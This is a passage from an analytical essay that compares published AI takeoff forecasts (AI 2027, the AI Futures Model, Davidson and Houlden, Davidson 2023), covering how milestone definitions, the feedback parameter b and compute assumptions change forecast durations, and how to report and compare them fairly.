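Small revisions to that estimate change *b* considerably. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists the three modellers' median values for the rate at which taste improves and for the best researcher's advantage over the median researcher. The table shows the *b* implied by those values if β and everything else stay at Lifland's December 2025 values.

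| Whose inputs | Rate of improvement | Best researcher's taste | Implied *b* | Time for 20 doublings, compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times the median | 1.2 | about 7 times |
| Lifland, summer 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 1.07 | 2.9 times |
| Halstead, summer 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.92 | 1.4 times |
| Kokotajlo, summer 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 0.89 | 1.3 times |

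Halstead and Kokotajlo may prefer other values of β, so the last two rows are only a rough guide to their views. But three people using the same model appear to fall on both sides of 1. They could agree on a definition of superintelligence and still disagree about how much changing that definition would matter.

A value of *b* also needs a unit. The AI Futures Model's 1.2 is for doublings of research taste. The same takeoff measured in doublings of software efficiency has a *b* of 2^(β − *m*), or about 1.05, because it takes about four doublings of software efficiency to double taste once. Applying 1.2 to a distance measured in software doublings would make the forecast takeoff far too slow.

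### A check against AI 2027's dates

The AI 2027 scenario provides a single trajectory for trying the rule. Kokotajlo and Lifland date each milestone from Superhuman Coder (SC) to superintelligence (ASI) and estimate how many times faster AI would be making software progress by then. The last two columns apply the rule to doublings of this speed-up, with the first doubling taking 2.6 months.

| Step | Speed-up from AI | Doublings | Time in the scenario | Rule, *b* = 0.73 | Rule, *b* = 1.2 |
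|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 5 to 25 times | 2.3 | 5 months | 5.0 months | 7 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 25 to 250 times | 3.3 | 3 months | 3.0 months | 17 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 250 to 2,000 times | 3.0 | 1 month | 1.0 month | 27 months |

A *b* of 0.73 reproduces all three intervals. This is only weak evidence for the rule, because two adjustable numbers had to match just three intervals, each rounded to a month, and because the model that informed the scenario already had acceleration built in. The table does show how much the last step depends on *b*. Moving the endpoint from SIAR to ASI adds one month in the scenario, but more than two years if *b* is 1.2. Suppose one forecast ended at SIAR, another ended at ASI, and the second was two years longer. Under the scenario's dynamics, the definitions would explain only one month of the difference.

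The median dates in the same forecast look quite different. They are July 2027 for SAR, November 2027 for SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, so the three steps take four, four and five months. A reader could easily conclude that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected progress to slow slightly near the end.

Their median inputs imply the opposite, that each step is shorter than the one before. By those inputs, people without AI would need 4, 19 and 95 years for the three steps. If the speed-up from AI rises by a constant percentage for each equal share of that work, the steps take 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months. The median dates are spaced differently because each comes from the full set of simulations, including those in which progress stalls, and stalling delays the later milestones most.

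Changing the endpoint from SIAR to ASI moves the early end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval by one month, their median by five months and the late end of the interval by more than 65 years. The interval for SIAR runs from May 2027 to 2034, and the interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. It is therefore much safer to compare two forecasts with different endpoints at the 10th percentile than at the 90th.

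### When *b* doesn't stay constant

The rule assumes that software feeds back on itself at a fixed rate and that nothing else changes. Growing compute breaks this assumption in slow takeoffs. If training compute quadruples every year, then at Lifland's original value of *m*, taste would double about every two years even if software stood still, so no doubling could take longer than that. With a *b* of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the rule alone gives 13 years for ten doublings and 93 years for twenty. With the two-year maximum, these fall to about 12 and 32 years, so going from ten doublings to twenty multiplies the duration by about 2.6 instead of 7.

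This is one reason a *b* above 1 doesn't have to mean a takeoff lasting decades. In an August 2026 interview on AXRP, Lifland's median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was still two years.

A forecaster who extended the early acceleration of a fast takeoff to a distant endpoint would make the takeoff much too short, because software can't keep improving forever. In Davidson and Houlden's model with median inputs, each doubling of software at first takes 0.97 times as long as the one before. That ratio passes 1 when software is a sixth of the way to its limits (counted in doublings), reaches 1.15 halfway there and is about 1.9 after four-fifths of the distance. Even at the top of their range for returns, acceleration stops 72% of the way.

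Minimum delays can matter even sooner. Suppose *b* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes three months, but no doubling can take less than one month because the company has to train a new model each time. From the fifth doubling onwards, the minimum applies and progress is exponential, with each doubling taking a month. Ten doublings take 13.6 months and twenty take 23.6, an increase of 74%, compared with 3% without the minimum.

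Much depends on whether the minimum time shrinks. Davidson and Houlden's version with retraining assumes that the company uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, which helps explain why retraining barely changed their results. That seems reasonable for training runs, since a more efficient method can reach the same ability with less computing. Similar shortening is less plausible for experiments that have to run for a fixed time, or for building a chip factory.

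The rule also can't connect some endpoints, because reaching them takes physical work. In AI 2027's "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the rapid build-up of robots, factories and power plants takes up 2028 and 2029. An endpoint defined by industrial output would therefore add about two years to the duration, while going from SIAR to ASI adds only a month. Lifland told AXRP that the time robots would take to double their numbers is hard to predict, and it depends on construction as well as software.

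## A worked comparison of published forecasts

AI 2027, the AI Futures Model, Davidson and Houlden's model, and Davidson's 2023 report are the takeoff forecasts people compare most often. Davidson and Houlden give no median duration, and the medians of the other three range from 13 months to about five years. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, and some comes from timing different events.

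### The headline results

In the table, SC is the Superhuman Coder, AC is the less demanding Automated Coder, and ASARA is AI that fully automates AI research.

| Forecast | From | To | Computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | SC, assumed in March 2027 | ASI | Fixed | Median 13 months; 80% interval from 3 months to more than 72 years |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | AC | ASI | Grows along a set path | 26% under one year, 43% under three; median about 5 years |
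| Lifland's own forecast | AC | ASI | Grows, with an allowance for AI's help in making chips | 30% under one year, 60% under three; median 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's own forecast, December 2025 | AC | ASI | Grows, with a similar allowance | Median about 18 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | ASARA | No fixed endpoint | Fixed | 57% for at least 3 years of progress in one year, 18% for at least 10 |
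| Davidson's model, 2023 | AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to automate all of them | Grows, with AI's help | Median 2.9 years; 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 |
| Davidson's own forecast, 2023 | Same | Same | Same | Median 3 years; 80% interval from 0.3 to 20 |

The medians don't all cover the same set of simulations. According to Open Philanthropy, the percentiles from Davidson's model include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. AI 2027's percentiles include every run, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high.

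Lifland raised his model's chance of a takeoff under one year by 4 percentage points and its chance of one under three years by 17. He did so mainly to allow for AI's help with chips and the wider economy, which takes time to arrive and so affects the three-year figure more. He also thought a company with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

His two-year median is older than the August 2026 publication date of the AXRP interview containing it. In that interview, Lifland still puts AC in 2032, although he had moved that date to mid-2030 by the spring. He also gives an 80% chance of reaching ASI within about ten years of AC, or perhaps slightly longer.

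Some changes since then point to a faster takeoff and others to a slower one. In the AI Futures Project's spring update, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in the model an earlier start tends to go with a faster takeoff. In its summer revision, allowing for training time slowed takeoff somewhat under both men's inputs, while Lifland's higher estimates for research taste sped it up. Both men still expect a faster takeoff than the model calculates. The December percentages are therefore a reasonable guide to their views, but probably only to within several percentage points.

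### Moving Davidson and Houlden's results to ASI

Greenblatt's evidence from language models suggests that an AI equal to the best human needs another 5 to 10 OOMs of effective compute to pass the ASI test. Davidson and Houlden count one OOM as one year of progress, so the relevant result from their model is the probability of 5 to 10 years of progress in one calendar year.

They publish a chance of 57% for three years and 18% for ten, so the figure for five years has to be interpolated. A straight line gives 46%. If the chance instead drops by the same amount each time the distance grows by a given percentage, the figure is 40%. The next table applies both methods and includes the 8.3 OOMs that Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM implies for a large profession.

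| Distance to ASI | Chance within four months | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs | 29% to 33% | 40% to 46% |
| 8.3 OOMs | 16% to 19% | 24% to 27% |
| 10 OOMs | 12% | 18% |

Changing the assumed distance to passing the ASI test can move the one-year chance from 18% to as much as 46%, even if every assumption about AI research stays the same. The longer distances are more likely because ASI has a large reference group, so 18% to 27% is the more likely range.

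Even this figure may overstate the chance of ASI within a year of ASARA. The percentages are based on the year of fastest progress in each simulation, which may not be the first. The model also covers only AI's research ability, while ASI has to excel at virtually all cognitive work. And if each ASARA copy only matches the researcher it replaces, rather than the best researcher, reaching ASI takes about one more OOM of progress, which lowers the estimate for the shortest distance to between 35% and 40%.

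Other choices raise the estimates. In the version of the model where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 32%, and interpolation gives about 50% for five years. Using Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 OOMs per year of progress would also raise the estimates, because ten OOMs would then be only 8.3 years of progress.

### What still differs from the AI Futures Model

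Lifland's 30% is just above the 18% to 27% range, but his forecast starts at AC, which probably comes well before ASARA. Davidson and Houlden think ASARA is closer to SC, and the AI Futures team has published a figure that starts at SC. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, 38% of simulations go from SC to ASI at least as fast as AI 2027's median of 13 months. From AC, the same model gave 26% within 12 months. Most of the 12-point difference comes from starting at the later milestone.

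| Forecast | Start | Chance of ASI within about a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | SC | 50% (within 13 months) |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | SC | 38% (within 13 months) |
| Davidson and Houlden, converted | ASARA | 18% to 27%, or up to 46% if ASI is only 5 OOMs away |

When the starting points are roughly matched, Davidson and Houlden's model appears 10 to 20 points more conservative than the AI Futures Model. Growing compute, which only the AI Futures Model includes, probably accounts for a small part of this gap, because Davidson has estimated that new chips would add little to total progress within a single year.

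The limits of software are a better candidate. In 40% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software reaches its limit before it has improved by 10 OOMs, and in about 23% before it has improved by 8.3. The AI Futures Model also has a ceiling, but its developers found that it usually has little effect on the time to ASI. Counting only the simulations in which software could reach ASI raises the estimate for 10 OOMs from 18% to 18/60, or 30%, and the estimate for 8.3 OOMs to between 31% and 35%. Those figures are close to 38%.

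The two groups may therefore agree fairly well about how fast AI would improve while improvement is still possible, and disagree mainly about where it stops. This reading is tentative because it combines an interpolated curve with Greenblatt's rough exchange rate, but directly comparing "57% for three years of progress" with "a median of five years" would not have revealed it.

### Davidson and Houlden's comparison with AI 2027

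Davidson and Houlden compared their results with AI 2027 and put the chance of a takeoff faster than its median at roughly 20%. They placed AI 2027 towards the fast end of their range.

The conditions are unusually similar, since both models hold compute fixed and start from similar points, SC and ASARA. The endpoints need converting because AI 2027 dates its milestones, while Davidson and Houlden's model only measures cumulative progress. Davidson and Houlden equate reaching a Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) with six years of progress beyond ASARA. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median time from SC to SIAR is eight months, so a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median would require six years of progress in less than eight months.

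Interpolating between the published results for four months and one year puts that chance at roughly a third. That is higher than 20%, but this estimate again counts the best eight months anywhere in a simulation, so the true figure should be lower. Using ASI as the finish, at 8.3 to 10 OOMs in 13 months, gives between 20% and 30%. The published figure is believable with either finish.

The 20% holds up less well if the conversion measures ability differently. The six years come from measuring ability by rank. In SDs, the distance is only 3.5 OOMs, and the chance of covering it in eight months is close to half. AI 2027 would then be near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, so the 20% isn't strong evidence that AI 2027 is extreme.

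The two forecasts also share some evidence. One of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of ASARA's initial speed-up starts from interviews conducted for AI 2027, in which researchers expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Agreement between the forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

Davidson and Houlden make two further comparisons, which need less conversion:

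- Bostrom found a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible, and they call their own forecast more conservative. Bostrom's endpoint for takeoff, strong superintelligence, is further away than ASI. If he allows for a longer journey in less time, his view is the more aggressive one whatever the exact exchange rate.
- The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven takeoff would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. Both statements concern the size of the improvement, so differences over how long it takes don't affect the comparison.

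### The AI Futures team's comparison with AI 2027

The 38% figure comes from comparing two models by largely the same group, each using Lifland's inputs. Both durations run from SC to ASI, so they can be compared without converting between compute and ability.

The definitions of ASI differ slightly. Kokotajlo and Lifland required AI to excel at every cognitive task, while the AI Futures Model requires this only for 95% of remote jobs. AI 2027 compared the best professional with the median of the whole field, while the newer model bases the comparison on a hypothetical in which everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. AI 2027 also measured "twice the gap" on a logarithmic scale of skill, while the newer model uses standard deviations. This change makes little difference if the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve, as the AI Futures Model assumes for research taste, because equal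 steps in standard deviations are then equal steps on the logarithmic scale.

AI 2027 probably used the stricter definition of superintelligence, since it allowed no exceptions. It also assumed no new chips. Both assumptions lengthen its forecast, yet its median is still shorter than the newer model's. The newer model therefore does expect a slower takeoff, and the slowdown is larger than the difference between the medians.

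The size of the difference is less certain. AI 2027's median applies to a world in which SC arrives in March 2027, while the 38% covers every start date in the newer model. Simulations that reach SC in 2027 tend to have stronger feedback, so presumably more than 38% of them match AI 2027's 13 months. The 38% also predates the summer changes to the model.

This figure coincidentally matches the 38% of Lifland's simulations in which research taste alone makes progress accelerate, a result that involves no endpoint. The simulations behind the two figures need not be the same, because a takeoff can finish within 13 months with weaker feedback if compute is growing and further automation of coding helps.

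The AI Futures Project has also compared AI 2027 with events, and estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The estimate is useful for adjusting the date of AC, which is how the project uses it. But it provides little evidence about how quickly AI would improve after taking over the research, because it covers a period in which people still did most of that work. It therefore gives little reason to divide the 13-month takeoff by 0.75 and forecast one of 17 months.

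Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less for takeoff than for the date when takeoff begins. In the near term, he expects arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than new data about the inputs. The drop from 50% to 38% fits that expectation, since it came mainly from a new way of estimating the feedback.

### Where Davidson's 2023 forecast fits

Davidson's three years mostly cover an earlier part of AI development. They end at full automation, well short of the ASI test, and his guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence is too loosely defined to cover the rest.

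Forecasts with similar numbers can still differ in what they mean. Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives the forecast he would make if AGI needed only about 10³¹ operations of training compute.

| Forecast | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, with the lower requirement | about 40% | about 70% | about 90% |
| Lifland | 30% | 60% | about 80% |

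The rows differ by about ten points throughout, but they cover different intervals, so the small gap doesn't show that the two men nearly agree. Davidson's row runs from 20% to 100% of tasks, and Lifland's runs from AC to ASI. Davidson's percentages would have been lower if he had extended his forecast to ASI, and probably higher if he had started from AC. The published figures don't show which change would be larger.

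Davidson's forecast covers the approach to full automation of AI research, while his later work with Houlden covers what happens afterwards. His median for automation to go from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks was five years, and that period ends at roughly the point where ASARA begins. He could hold both views at once, so a difference between the numbers would not mean he had changed his mind.

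The end of one period only approximately matches the start of the other, because Davidson's research tasks include work on hardware, which ASARA does not have to do. Anyone adding the two periods together would also have to account for the different assumptions about compute.

### The verdicts

| Pair | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model | Directly comparable | Both end at ASI under nearly the same definition, but the start must be SC in both |
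| AI 2027 and Davidson and Houlden | Convertible | The starts and compute assumptions are close, and an exchange rate between OOMs and ability links the endpoints |
| AI Futures Model and Davidson and Houlden | Convertible | The same exchange rate applies, but compute grows in only one model |
| AI 2027 and Davidson 2023 | Not comparable | No supported link connects full automation with ASI |
| AI Futures Model and Davidson 2023 | Not comparable | The same link is missing, and the starts differ as well |
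| Davidson and Houlden and Davidson 2023 | Not comparable | The forecasts cover mostly successive stages of AI development |

Despite the label "directly comparable", AI 2027's 13 months can't be compared directly with Lifland's two years, because the two periods start at different points and one is a model's output while the other is a personal judgement. The comparable figures are their probabilities of going from SC to ASI within 13 months, 50% and 38%.

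The "convertible" verdicts hold better for short periods than for long ones. Davidson and Houlden's published results cover progress within four months and within one year. Their model could also give a probability of ASI within ten years, but it would assume that a company gets no new chips in that time, which nobody expects.

A forecast marked "not comparable" could still be made comparable. Davidson's model tracks effective compute after full automation, so someone could choose an ASI threshold and rerun it. The result would depend on a part of the model that he didn't design for that purpose.

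### Reporting a duration

A good report of a takeoff forecast fits into one or two sentences. For AI 2027, it could read:

> In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's model gave a median of 13 months between two milestones. The first is an AI that outperforms a company's best coders, assumed to arrive in March 2027. The second is an AI that exceeds the best professionals at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. The model holds computing power fixed and includes no pause. In at least a tenth of its runs, the second AI arrives after 2100 or never.

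This is much longer than "AI 2027 predicts a one-year takeoff", but readers would have to guess at any part that was left out. A writer with less space should drop the interval first and keep the two events.

Now consider a comparison that sounds reasonable:

In 2023, Davidson expected takeoff to last three years. By 2026, Lifland expected it to last two, so the predicted time to superintelligence has become shorter.

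Davidson's three years don't end at superintelligence, and Lifland's two years start from a different event. The change from three to two is therefore not a trend in anything. A comparison that uses the same start and nearly the same endpoint gives a different answer:

The estimated chance of going from a Superhuman Coder to superintelligence within 13 months was 50% in AI 2027's model in April 2025 and 38% in the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs that December. The estimate was lower even though the newer model includes growth in computing power.
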